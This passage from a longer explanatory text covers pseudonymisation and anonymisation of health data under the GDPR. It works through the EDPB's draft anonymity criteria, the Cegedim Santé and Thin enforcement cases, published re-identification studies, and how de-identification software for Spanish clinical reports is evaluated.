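A hospital that holds both the patients' identities and the key can always reverse the coding. It can give up some of that power by having an outside body, often called a trust centre, make the codes. This also lets several institutions combine their data. The EDPB describes a register of dental implants that works as follows:

1. The dentist gives the patient a temporary code.
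2. The dentist sends the medical data to the register and the patient's identity to the trust centre, each with the temporary code.
3. The trust centre looks up the patient's permanent code, or creates one, and sends it to the register with the temporary code.
4. The register attaches the permanent code to the medical data, and everyone deletes the temporary one.

The register can now follow a patient from one dentist to another without learning who the patient is, and the trust centre knows who the patients are without seeing their medical data. If professional secrecy prevents the institutions from disclosing identities even to the trust centre, they can hash the identifiers with a shared key before sending them. The trust centre then hashes the results again with its own key, so reversing the codes requires both keys.

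The arrangement still allows a participant to be identified in an emergency. In another of the EDPB's examples, a study shows that a participant faces a serious health risk. The trust centre reverses the code, and the hospital that last supplied data on the participant contacts them.

### The pseudonymisation domain

All these methods protect identifiers such as the DNI. How much of the rest of the record a hospital has to change depends on who might read it. The EDPB introduced the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the setting in which the controller wants to prevent attribution, including the people in it, the systems they use and the information they can reach. The domain can be one department, one outside institute, or everyone who might try to steal the data.

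A smaller domain generally allows the controller to keep more detail. Suppose the invented hospital confines its coded reports to five engineers on an isolated system with no access to patient records or the internet. If an assessment finds an insignificant risk that the reports could be linked to other information, the EDPB would let the hospital leave indirect identifiers in place. That might work for most of the 100,000 patients, but it would not work for the nurse if one of the engineers came from her village.

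If the hospital also wants to count pseudonymisation as protection against hackers, it has to include them in the domain and consider what they could find out. It can then no longer rely on the system being isolated. It would have to remove the nurse's age, job and village, or at least make them much vaguer. If it keeps those details because only five people see the file, it cannot claim after a theft that the thieves could not have recognised anyone.

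The EDPB said when it opened the consultation that this would leave room for later case law, but it does not seem to have published a final version since *EDPS v SRB*. The draft's summary needs revising in light of that judgment, because it treats pseudonymised data as personal even when different parties hold the data and the additional information. The body of the text is more careful and makes the answer depend on whether somebody could combine the two by reasonably likely means. The technical advice on keys and tables is unaffected by this issue.

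### What a controller gains

The clearest benefit of pseudonymisation is security. If a thief copies the coded file but not the key, patients are likely to suffer less harm, and the EDPB accepts that this can affect whether the hospital must tell them about the theft. The hospital may still have to tell them, because the thief can read the file's contents. Discharge reports may reveal a great deal about who the patients are, while laboratory values may not reveal much.

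Pseudonymisation also serves data minimisation, because it withholds patients' identities from engineers who do not need to know them. Article 89 GDPR mentions it as a possible safeguard for scientific research. A private company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground can cite the reduced risk when it weighs those interests against the patients'. The EDPB considers that the legal ground for the main processing also covers pseudonymising the data, so the hospital does not need a separate one.

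Patients keep their rights over pseudonymised data. If the nurse asks for her data, a hospital that holds the key can find her coded report and normally has to include it. Even an institute without the key should respond if she can supply her code and prove that it is hers. The EDPB wants such institutes to tell people how to obtain their codes. If a security failure lets someone reverse the coding without permission, the controller has had a personal data breach and may have to report it to the data-protection authority.

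### The Cegedim Santé fine

In September 2024 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000 in a case that depended on whether data were pseudonymous or anonymous. The company sells practice software to doctors. About 25,000 practices and 500 health centres use its products, according to the CNIL's *Health data* (2024). Doctors who used one of them, Crossway, could get a discount on the software by joining an "observatory" that extracted data from their patients' files. Cegedim Santé passed the data to customers for studies and statistics.

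The CNIL's full decision, *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), lists the data Cegedim Santé collected. The data included each patient's year of birth, sex, occupational category, region and consultation dates, along with allergies, personal and family medical history, height, weight, blood pressure, diagnoses, prescriptions, sick leave and test results. It did not include names. Each patient had a code that did not derive from their identity, and a patient who also saw a doctor at another practice had a different code there. The company considered the data anonymous.

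The CNIL's sanctions committee disagreed, mainly because the code linked everything one doctor had recorded about a patient. The official presenting the case had taken a small extract and, using only Excel and the company's own list of codes, quickly traced the care of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness.

The company's best argument was that he did not find out the child's name. Cegedim Santé said that he had isolated a record, not identified a patient. It added that several people might share the known characteristics, and that nobody could be sure the person they were looking for was in the database. The CNIL answered that the law requires only that a person be identifiable, and that someone who could isolate a record using an extract could get further using the full database and outside information. The company also had a table of the participating doctors' names, though a separate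 team managed it.

That answer is reasonable, but the committee inferred the last step, from an isolated record to a known person, without demonstrating it. After *EDPS v SRB*, a company would probably contest more strongly whether it could realistically identify the person itself. A court in Milan had already wanted more evidence in a similar dispute involving the group's Italian subsidiary, and called for an independent expert assessment. In the meantime, it suspended publication of the Italian authority's decision, but not the fine.

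Cegedim Santé's own evidence did little to show that its data were anonymous. Its internal risk study combined only year of birth, sex and whether the patient had children, ignoring the diagnoses, prescriptions and dates. An outside expert concluded that the data were anonymous, but also found that it was possible to single out an individual in the database. Both assessments dealt with the less detailed data that the company had collected since 2022, on which the CNIL declined to rule. The expert also stressed the company's strong security, but the committee replied that security has no bearing on whether data are personal.

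The first of the two breaches followed directly from the company's mistaken belief that its data were anonymous, which led it not to ask patients for consent or obtain the authorisation that French law required. The second was in how it collected data. When a doctor merely looked up a patient's reimbursement history, the software automatically downloaded twelve months of it, and the company received a copy. The fine covered both breaches, so it is not possible to tell how much of it was due to the mistake about anonymity.

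Cegedim Santé replied in *Précisions concernant la décision de sanction de la CNIL* (2024) that the decision concerned only 2,000 volunteer doctors and contradicted two earlier CNIL inspections. The second claim has some support, since a letter the CNIL sent in 2014, after one of those inspections, referred to patients' anonymity. The CNIL explained that the word had then meant the absence of directly identifying data. Usage had since changed, and the committee held that the company was responsible for keeping up with the change.

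### One code for ten years of visits

The stable code for each patient counted most against Cegedim Santé, but it also makes such data useful. A researcher studying whether a drug prescribed in 2016 led to kidney disease in 2025 has to know that the two entries concern the same person.

A rough calculation shows how easily visit dates can identify a patient. Suppose 100,000 patients each visit a hospital ten times in ten years, with the visits spread evenly over 3,650 days. About 274 patients then come in on any given day, so someone who knows one date on which the nurse attended will find 273 other patients who match it. Each of these has nine other visits, so each has about a 9 in 3,650 chance of also matching a second known date. On average, only 0.7 other patients match both dates, and about 0.0015 match a third as well. Real visits cluster, since dialysis patients come on fixed days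 and clinics close at weekends, but three dates, which an employer or an ex-husband could easily know, would probably still pick out most patients.

If every visit had its own code, the same three dates would match three groups of about 274 records, and no code would show which records belonged to the same person. The EDPB therefore prefers a new code for each transaction where the purpose allows it. It accepts one code per person only if linking the records may become necessary and would be lawful, and it warns that such codes may do little to reduce the harm from a leak. The French health ministry's statistics department reached a similar view in a study that Cegedim Santé had cited in its defence. The CNIL pointed out that the department had also warned in the study that resemblances to a known person could add up over successive yearly releases until identification was almost certain.

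A hospital can use a different key for each research project, so that a patient's records can be linked within a project but not across projects. It can also keep the linked data on its own system and give researchers only the results of approved queries, as the EDPB suggests in one of its examples.

The invented hospital does not need long-term codes, because its model will summarise one stay at a time. It does have to keep all of a patient's reports in the same set, either training or test, because the model could otherwise score well by memorising details about the patient. It can do this by sorting the patients into the two sets first and then giving every stay a fresh code. Some stays will still be linkable through the text of their reports, because discharge reports usually recount the patient's history. Two reports that list the same three operations in the same years very likely concern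 the same person, whatever their codes.

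## What makes data anonymous

Two discharge reports that recount the same operations remain connected whatever codes the hospital gives them. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) lists this as one of three risks that anonymous data must withstand. The Working Party, which the EDPB replaced in 2018, defined them as follows:

- Singling out: someone can isolate the records that identify a person in a dataset.
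- Linkability: someone can connect two records about the same person or group, within one database or across two.
- Inference: someone can deduce one attribute of a person from other attributes, with significant probability.

The Working Party found that none of the common techniques removed all three of these risks with certainty. Some techniques change values at random, for example by making a patient's height accurate only to within 10 cm. Others make values coarser, for example by giving a region instead of a city. Random changes can fail because medical facts depend on one another. If a hospital shuffles the reasons for admission among its patients but leaves their symptoms and departments in place, a reader can spot the mismatches and may be able to undo the shuffling.

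Since *EDPS v SRB*, the 2014 opinion has been out of date on one important point. The Working Party held that individual records remained personal data for everyone as long as the controller kept the originals. Hospitals have to keep their originals, so on that view they could never have given a research institute anonymous patient-level data.

The EDPB's draft of July 2026 turns the three risks into three criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A controller can treat data that meet all three as anonymous. If the data fail any of them, the controller has to investigate further, but the data may still turn out to be anonymous.

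### No Record Isolation

Data meet this criterion if they contain no combination of attribute values that is unique to one person. The EDPB counts everything in the data that is known to relate to the same person as one "record", so ten visits under one code are one record even if they fill ten rows. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a table lists the sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease of five patients. No two patients share all four values, so the table does not meet the criterion.

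If N patients are spread evenly and independently over M possible combinations of attributes, the chance that no other patient shares a given patient's combination is (1 − 1/M)^(N−1), which is close to e^(−N/M). The expected number of unique patients is therefore about N·e^(−N/M), or 100,000·e^(−100,000/M) for the invented hospital.

Two sexes, 90 birth years and 50 postcodes give 9,000 combinations, with about eleven patients in each. Adding the day of admission within one year multiplies the combinations by 365 and makes nearly every patient unique.

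| Details in each record | Combinations (M) | Unique patients expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, birth year, postcode | 9,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Sex, birth year, postcode, day of admission | 3,285,000 | about 97,000 |
| Sex, birth year, postcode, month of admission | 108,000 | about 40,000 |
| Sex, five-year age band, postcode, month of admission | 21,600 | about 1,000 |
| Sex, five-year age band, postcode, quarter of admission | 7,200 | fewer than 1 |

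Replacing the day of admission with the month leaves more records unique than one might expect. The hospital has to make both age and date less precise before almost no record is unique, and by then the file is useless for studying questions such as how weekend admission affects survival.

Real data are not uniform. Hospital patients are disproportionately old and arrive more often on some days than others, so more of them share a combination than they would in uniform data, and 97,000 is probably too high. The figure of one or two is probably much too low, because postcodes differ in size. If 60 of the patients came from the nurse's village, which has its own postcode, and were spread evenly over the 180 combinations of sex and birth year, about 43 of them would be unique even without their jobs or admission dates.

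A record can be unique without identifying anyone. When data contain unique records, the controller has to check whether anyone could use one to single out the person, given the other information they could reasonably obtain. PPC Land reports the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects them to an identifiable customer, so the survey can still be anonymous.

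A medical equivalent might be a file containing twenty undated blood values for each patient. Each patient's set of values would probably be unique, but a neighbour would not know anyone's values. The hospital's laboratory would know them, so the file would remain personal data for the hospital. The nurse's neighbours, by contrast, know her age, job and village, which together make her record unique.

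### No Linkage

For this criterion, the controller tests whether someone could match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. The EDPB thinks data are likely to pass if the information has not been recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with similar information that has. One of its examples is a physiological state that varies over time, if many patients in the dataset have similar values. A single blood-pressure reading might therefore qualify, unlike a date of birth.

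In the best-known failure of anonymisation, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees released records of their hospital visits in the 1990s, without names but with each patient's postcode, sex and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and used it to find the record of the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only he lived in his postcode area. The match alone did not prove that the record was his, because a voter roll omits some residents, but press reports that he had been in hospital supported it.

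Sweeney then estimated how many other people could be identified in the same way. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she used 1990 census figures to calculate that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. Even at the lower figure, anyone with a complete register could identify most of the population from these three details.

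Later studies used records of behaviour, which resemble a patient's history more closely. Netflix published 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers, with names removed and some ratings slightly altered. According to the Article 29 Working Party, researchers found that they could single out 99% of the customer records using eight ratings with dates accurate to within 14 days, and 68% using two ratings with dates accurate to within three days. In a study of the movements of 1.5 million people over 15 months, knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them, and two times were enough for more than half.

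These percentages measure how often a few known facts match only one record, not how often a stranger could obtain those facts and put a name to the record. That has happened, for example after the internet company AOL released twenty million search terms from over 650,000 users in 2006. AOL had replaced each user's ID with a number, but people publicly identified some of the users from their searches.

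Controllers often answer such findings by pointing out that they release only a sample. A record that is unique in the sample may also match someone outside it, so an attacker cannot be sure of a match. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested this defence in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). They trained a statistical model on incomplete data to estimate how likely a record unique in the sample was to be unique in the population. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Few attackers know 15 attributes of their target, but the study undermines the idea that sampling alone protects people.

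In 2025 the same three researchers published *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, which describes how identification accuracy changes as the population being searched grows. A method that works on a few hundred volunteers may do much worse on a whole country, so a controller should not simply apply the accuracy rate from a small test to a larger population.

If data fail the No Linkage criterion, the EDPB wants the controller to examine the combined data. Weld's hospital record was personal data because matching it with another dataset led directly to his name. If that dataset had contained only sex, birth year and part of a postcode, many people would have shared those values and the match might have identified nobody. The controller would then test the combined data against all three criteria again.

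### k-anonymity and l-diversity

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati developed k-anonymity as a remedy. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it appears in at least k records. A controller achieves this by making values coarser or deleting unusual records. The invented table below is 3-anonymous because each combination of sex, birth period and postcode area appears in three records.

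| Sex | Born | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1975–79 | 280 | Asthma |
| Woman | 1975–79 | 280 | Diabetes |
| Woman | 1975–79 | 280 | Breast cancer |
| Man | 1960–64 | 280 | Heart attack |
| Man | 1960–64 | 280 | Heart attack |
| Man | 1960–64 | 280 | Heart attack |

Suppose someone knows that her neighbour, a man born in 1962, is in the table. She cannot tell which row is his, but she still learns that he had a heart attack, because all three men had one.

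l-diversity deals with this by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive attribute, here the diagnosis, in each group. The women's group has three and the men's has one, so the table as a whole has l = 1. The hospital could put all six patients in one group, "born 1960–79", and drop the sex column. The neighbour would then see four different diagnoses and could only guess at a heart attack with a 50% chance of being right. A researcher would no longer be able to compare men with women.

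Someone can still infer a patient's diagnosis from a group with several diagnoses if one is much more common than the others. In an example from the Article 29 Working Party, ten of eleven men born in 1964 had a heart attack and the other had a cholesterol problem. Anyone who knows that a man is in this group can be about 91% sure that he had a heart attack. A stricter rule, t-closeness, requires the diagnoses in each group to occur in roughly the same proportions as in the whole table.

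This depends on listing the indirect identifiers correctly. The Working Party warns that controllers can make k look larger by leaving some out. If the hospital forgot that occupation can identify people, it might report groups of ten even though the nurse was the only nurse in her group.

The No Record Isolation criterion covers every attribute, including the diagnosis, so it gives a different result for the invented table. Each woman's row is unique and fails. The men's rows are identical and pass, so a controller that applied only this criterion would focus on the women and overlook the men, whose diagnoses are the ones the table reveals.

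### No Inference

The men's table fails the No Inference criterion. Data pass if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also rely on the data being tested, not be obtainable from general knowledge or data about the wider population, and be liable to affect the person's rights and interests when used.

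Almost no medical statistic would be anonymous without the requirement that an inference rely on the data. Suppose the hospital publicly reports that 300 of its 1,000 heart-failure patients returned within a month. A colleague who knows that the nurse has heart failure may infer that she had a 30% chance of returning. That conclusion is about her, but it comes from a pattern that holds for heart-failure patients in general.

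The EDPB proposes a comparison to separate the two situations. D is the original dataset, and D′ is a copy without any of the nurse's data. The hospital applies the same anonymisation process, A, to both, which gives A(D) and A(D′). If someone could draw the same conclusion about the nurse from either output, the conclusion does not depend on her data, but if they could draw it only from A(D), that output relates to her.

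In the heart-failure example, removing the nurse changes the result from 300 of 1,000 to either 299 or 300 of 999. Both are still about 30%, so the colleague would reach the same conclusion. The result is different if the hospital publishes a table of complications by disease and village, and one row shows a single patient with the nurse's rare disease, who developed kidney failure. A neighbour who knows the nurse has the disease then learns that she developed kidney failure. That row would not exist without her data, so the table contains information about her.

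The EDPB offers this comparison for cases where nobody can trace how an inference arises, for example because an opaque computer program produced it. A full check would repeat the comparison for every patient. Differential privacy achieves something similar by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can change the output. If the hospital has deleted the original, it can no longer make the comparison, but it may try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

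Publishing only totals does not always prevent such inferences, because people can subtract one total from another. Suppose a hospital reports 40 hepatitis C patients in its district, and a separate report gives 39 for the main town. Anyone with both reports can work out that one patient lives outside the town. If the rest of the district is a single small village, someone who knows the village may be able to identify the patient.

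Just being in a dataset can be sensitive. In the EDPB's example, finding out that Alex is in a rowing club's data reveals that he is a member. The same discovery in an addiction clinic's file would be far more harmful.

Showing that data are anonymous is harder when they fail No Inference than when they merely contain a unique record, because the inference already concerns an identifiable person. The controller can still check whether anyone who might obtain the data could also obtain the other information needed for the inference. If only the hospital has the second hepatitis report, the first may be anonymous for everyone else.

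### The simplified and contextual approaches

The EDPB lets controllers apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, a controller ignores differences in what people know or can do, and asks whether anybody could identify someone. If nobody could, the data are anonymous and the assessment ends. If somebody could, the controller can treat the data as personal or switch to the contextual approach, which examines each relevant person or organisation separately.

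Under the simplified approach, a hospital may be too cautious and apply the GDPR to data that are legally anonymous for their recipient. The contextual approach follows the legal test more closely, but a hospital that overlooks what someone knows may wrongly declare the data anonymous. The EDPB therefore recommends a safety margin. It also notes that the simplified approach is not a separate legal standard, so a patient could not prove that a hospital broke the law just by showing that somebody could identify her.

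The EDPB illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, birth year and shortened postcode. The institute has deleted the original personal data and has strong security, but it assumes the table might leak. It therefore considers its authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass the data to. A friend or relative could work out a patient's diagnosis if they knew the patient was in the table. The institute concludes that a friend or relative with this knowledge is extremely unlikely to receive the table after a leak, and that none of the people it has considered would know who was included.

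That conclusion seems optimistic. Hackers sometimes publish what they steal, and then a patient's relatives can read it. The argument is also weaker for a hospital than for the institute, whose staff never met the patients. Many of the invented hospital's employees know that the nurse was admitted, because they treated her or work with her.

### The Italian decision on Thin

The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, considered a similar problem in June 2023, three years before the EDPB's draft. Thin S.r.l., the Cegedim group's Italian subsidiary, collected what it considered anonymous data from general practitioners for medical research. One of the doctors complained. The authority fined the company €15,000 for breaches of Articles 5(1)(a), 9 and 13 GDPR, according to Enforcement Tracker.

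*Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023), a criticism of the decision by the law firm Trevisan & Cuonzo, describes how Thin processed the data. Thin replaced each patient's ID with a random code, then applied a hash function to produce a new 64-character code. It reduced dates of birth to years and put height and weight into broad ranges. An independent company then tried to re-identify patients, and Thin discarded any data that seemed risky. The authority still considered the data personal because a single code linked all the data about each patient.

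The firm objected that a code does not identify anyone unless somebody can find out whose it is. It gave the example of a man in Milan, born in 1993 and weighing between 70 and 80 kilos, who was diagnosed with a viral infection on 10 January 2023. The firm argued that nobody could name him from these details, and that the authority had not shown how Thin could have done so.

The firm is right about the missing step, and the EDPB's draft now supports its position. Thin's records fail No Record Isolation if each patient's history is unique, but the authority would then have to examine whether anybody could realistically single out a patient. The example of the man in Milan is less convincing because it contains one diagnosis on one date, while a stable code is meant to connect many such entries.

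Thin appealed, and a court in Milan asked for an independent expert assessment. law.co.il's *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026) reported in March that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had since rejected challenges by three companies in the Cegedim group to fines totalling €1.8 million. By March 2021, one of the companies' two databases held 13.4 million consultations under 4 million patient codes, an average of more than three per code. The other contained about 78 million client identifiers from 8,500 pharmacies.

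### One identifiable patient in 100,000

If the invented hospital protected 99,999 patients but left the nurse identifiable, the EDPB would still treat the whole file as personal data unless the hospital handled her record separately. The risk of identification must be insignificant for every patient, though it need not be the same for all of them. Removing one or two patients who stand out has little effect on the dataset. This is harder for researchers studying rare diseases, because the patients they would need to remove are the ones they want to study.

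A correct guess does not make a dataset personal if the attacker cannot tell that it is correct. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone uses data on a large organisation's employees to infer their salaries, but the inference is reliable for only one employee and there is no way to tell which. The attacker cannot treat that employee differently from the others, so the method does not breach No Inference. If the attacker could tell which salary was right, the method would breach it even though it worked for only one person.

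Anonymising the reports is itself processing, so it needs a legal ground and a health-data exception. The EDPB presumes that the ground and exception for the earlier processing also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. This helps a research team that already has permission to use identifiable records and anonymises its results, but it is less helpful for a hospital that collected reports to treat patients and now wants an anonymous file to train a model.

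The Article 29 Working Party was more generous in 2014, when it regarded anonymisation as compatible with the original purpose as long as the process reliably produced anonymous data. The EDPB also expects the hospital to tell patients that it will use their data this way, and to keep records of the method and tests after the work is finished.

Data that is anonymous now may not stay anonymous. The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. Patients used to be protected by the tedium of searching news reports, obituaries and social media for thousands of people, but an agent can do that search. If a file was anonymous for an institute only because the hospital kept certain information secret, and thieves publish that information, the institute may suddenly hold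 personal data. The EDPB expects whoever suffered the theft, here the hospital, to work out whether it must report a breach.

If the hospital's anonymisation method never worked, the hospital has been processing health data outside the rules from the beginning. The new draft does not require controllers to reassess data they assessed under the 2014 opinion. The periodic checks the EDPB recommends can do little to protect a file that is already on the internet, because nobody can recall the copies.

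### Objections to the draft

Researchers can reasonably object that the criteria are too strict for detailed data. Almost any detailed patient record is unique, so a hospital that wants to share individual records will usually fail the No Record Isolation criterion. It must then work out what every relevant person might know. A small hospital may decide that this isn't worth the effort, especially when a mistake would mean it had processed health data unlawfully.

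*Anonymisation After SRB*, by the legal commentator digidata, partly answers this objection. On digidata's reading, the draft leaves room for anonymous individual-level data, and "singling out" should not by itself settle whether data are anonymous. The Thin decision might have gone differently under that approach. Researchers can also accept that their data are personal and use them under the GDPR's research rules. This involves more paperwork but may be safer than relying on a disputed claim of anonymity.

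Others worry that the relative approach is too lax, because access controls can help take a file outside the GDPR. Data may be anonymous for an institute only because it keeps them secure, yet once they are anonymous, the GDPR no longer requires the institute to secure them. The EDPB tries to close this gap by requiring assessors to consider hackers and dishonest employees where relevant, but its own example of a leak that never reaches anyone who knows the patients suggests that the gap remains.

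digidata (2026), in *Context Is Not a Loophole*, replies that making lawful anonymisation unattractive can backfire. Organisations may simply go on using personal data under more complicated and less transparent arrangements. This is a good argument against demanding zero risk, which the CJEU has never required. It does not justify assuming that a leaked file will stay among strangers. For the institute, the cautious solution would be to assume that a relative might see the table and to make the diagnoses or other details coarser until that no longer mattered.

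The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December. In the draft's summary, the EDPB says that data meeting all three criteria "can be safely considered anonymous", but later it says only that they "may be regarded as anonymous". The final version could clarify whether the two phrases give controllers different levels of assurance, which would matter to a hospital deciding whether to release 100,000 records.

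## De-identifying clinical text

A hospital can make a table less revealing by changing whole columns, for example by replacing every date of birth with a year. A discharge report has no columns, and the patient's surname may appear in the first line and again, misspelt, in a paragraph about her medication. The report may also name relatives and staff. Many Spanish surnames are ordinary words. *Delgado* means "thin", so software that deletes it everywhere will also delete it from a doctor's remark about a patient's weight.

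Some identifiers mean nothing to people outside the hospital. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Texas Children's Hospital, where notes contain the abbreviation TCH, the names of hospital buildings and four-digit pager numbers. Other passages contain no names or numbers but can still identify the patient by describing what happened to them.

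De-identification means finding details that could identify a patient and removing or replacing them. De-identified text is not necessarily anonymous in law. Much of the research follows the Safe Harbor method of the US health-privacy law HIPAA, which lists 18 kinds of identifier. Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep ages under 90 and does not list occupations, so a report that meets it could still contain the words "47-year-old nurse".

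### One report, before and after

Suppose the nurse's discharge report reads as follows, with every name invented, including the village's:

> Marta Ferrer Soler, 47, a nurse from Riudolmos, came in on 3 March 2025 with breathlessness. It began in the weeks after the fire at the care home where she works. She needed oxygen through a Venturi mask. Her sister Núria has the same disease. A CT scan on 4 March suggested pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, and Dr Puig confirmed it on 6 March. Sra. Ferer went home on 11 March and will ring extension 4417 for her results.

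Spanish guidelines cover more than Safe Harbor, including occupations and relatives. Under them, the report contains twelve identifiers: the patient's name and its misspelt repetition, her age, job and village, her sister, the doctor, the extension and four dates.

The hospital starts with annotation, in which people mark every identifier in a sample of reports. It needs this sample to train and test the software. *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* (Lima-López, Farré-Maduell and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation of CARMEN-I, a collection of 2,000 documents from Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. Linguists marked the identifiers using suggestions from existing software, and at least two people reviewed each document.

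Software then searches the remaining reports. Fixed rules work well for identifiers with a regular format, such as dates and email addresses. Trained models also use the surrounding words, so they can often tell whether "Delgado" is a doctor's surname or the Spanish word for "thin". Unlike outside researchers, the hospital already holds the patient's name and card number in her structured record, so it can search for them directly. Suppose its software finds ten of the twelve identifiers but misses the misspelt surname and the extension, and also wrongly marks "Venturi", a type of oxygen mask, as a surname.

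The simplest treatment is masking, which puts a label such as NAME or DATE in place of each identifier. The alternative is a surrogate, a false but realistic detail of the same kind. The CARMEN-I software takes names from lists published by Spain's statistics institute, changes ages by up to four years, and moves all the dates in a document by the same random number of days. With similar rules and a shift of 23 days, the nurse's report might become:

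> Carmen Ortega Vidal, 49, an electrician from Almansa, came in on 26 March 2025 with breathlessness. It began in the weeks after the fire at the care home where she works. She needed oxygen through a Molina mask. Her cousin Pilar has the same disease. A CT scan on 27 March suggested pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, and Dr Serra confirmed it on 29 March. Sra. Ferer went home on 3 April and will ring extension 4417 for her results.

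The scan still takes place a day after admission and the stay still lasts eight days, so the timeline of the illness stays intact. Surrogates also protect patients when the software misses a name, which researchers call hiding in plain sight. In a masked report, "Ferer" would be the only surname left and obviously real. With surrogates it is one of several surnames, although a careful reader may wonder why Carmen Ortega is later called Sra. Ferer.

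The surrogates have to be consistent, but not across all of a patient's documents. The CARMEN-I software reuses a surrogate when exactly the same words recur in a document and chooses new surrogates for the next document, which makes it harder to link two documents about one patient. This would be a problem for the invented hospital if it trained its model on ward notes paired with the discharge report for the same stay. If the patient is Carmen in the notes and Lucía in the report, the model learns to change patients' names. The hospital should use one set of surrogates and one date shift for each stay, and new ones for the next. It may have to build this itself, since few open tools can both invent realistic details and keep them the same from one note to the next, according to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes an open de-identification engine.

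The last step is manual review. In the CARMEN-I project, clinicians read masked versions of the documents and looked for medical details that might identify a patient, such as rare conditions, uncommon procedures or a long list of specific illnesses. They then accepted or rejected each document.

A reviewer of the nurse's report should catch "Ferer", the extension and the Molina mask. It is harder to deal with the rest of the report, which describes a woman in her forties with a very rare lung disease who works at a care home that had a fire. The local newspaper probably covered the fire, and people in the village may well know who fell ill afterwards. The hospital could delete the sentence about the fire, but a lung specialist would want to know about the smoke.

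Palacios and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each in hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data contained no patient names or addresses but did give the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers test detection software by comparing its output with the human annotation. They count the identifiers it marked correctly (true positives, TP), the ordinary passages it marked by mistake (false positives, FP) and the identifiers it missed (false negatives, FN). Marimon, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, in *Automatic De-Identification of Medical Texts in Spanish*, give the usual formulas:

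- Precision, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of marked passages that really are identifiers.
- Recall, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of identifiers that the software found.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) combines the two.

The nurse's report has 10 true positives, 1 false positive and 2 false negatives, so precision is 10/11 (91%), recall is 10/12 (83%) and F1 is 87%.

Recall matters most for privacy, because every missed identifier stays in the text. Low precision means that clinical content is removed by mistake. F1 weights the two equally, so software can have a high F1 and still leave many identifiers in the text. Software with 99% precision and 90% recall has the same F1, about 94%, as software with 90% precision and 99% recall, but it leaves ten times as many identifiers behind. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, a test at a single hospital, one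 model had an F1 of 0.910 but missed 15% of the identifying text.

Tests also differ in what they count as a success. Some require the software to mark exactly the right words, while others accept any overlap. Under the looser rule, software that removes only "Marta Ferrer" from "Marta Ferrer Soler" gets full credit.

### How many identifiers get through

Suppose each of the hospital's 100,000 reports contains ten direct identifiers, a million in all. At 99% recall, the software misses 10,000 of them. If the misses are independent, the software removes all ten identifiers from about 90.4% of reports (0.99¹⁰) and leaves at least one in the other 9.6%.

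| Recall | Direct identifiers left | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | about 40,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | about 9,600 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | about 100 |

Real misses are not independent. Software that fails to recognise an abbreviation will probably miss it every time, and it may miss every identifier in a badly formatted report. When misses cluster, the same 10,000 missed identifiers fall in fewer reports. In the extreme case, 1,000 reports would each keep all ten of their identifiers. Most patients would then be safer, but those in the 1,000 reports would have no protection.

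Ten identifiers per report may also be too low an estimate. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested software on American discharge summaries that contained about 59 marked identifiers each. If software caught 99% of them and its misses were independent, about 45% of such reports would still contain at least one. Many of the missed identifiers would be dates or doctors' names, which reveal less than the patient's surname.

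Reviewers cannot realistically catch everything the software misses. At five minutes a report, reading all 100,000 would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. Checking a sample is much faster but gives limited assurance. If 1,000 of the reports (1%) still contained an identifier, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding none.

### Spanish and Catalan records

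Software for de-identifying Spanish clinical text performed well in a 2019 competition called MEDDOCAN. Marimon and colleagues took 1,000 clinical case reports chosen by a physician, and health documentalists added identifying details of the sort found in discharge summaries. Eighteen teams trained their systems on 500 of the reports, tuned them on 250 and were tested on the other 250. The best system had a recall of 0.969 and an F1 of 0.970, and its recall rose to 0.975 when the organisers ignored whether it had put each identifier in the right category.

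The details added to the 1,000 reports included 2,014 patient names but only 37 occupations, nine of them in the test set. The competition therefore showed very little about whether software would detect a patient's occupation.

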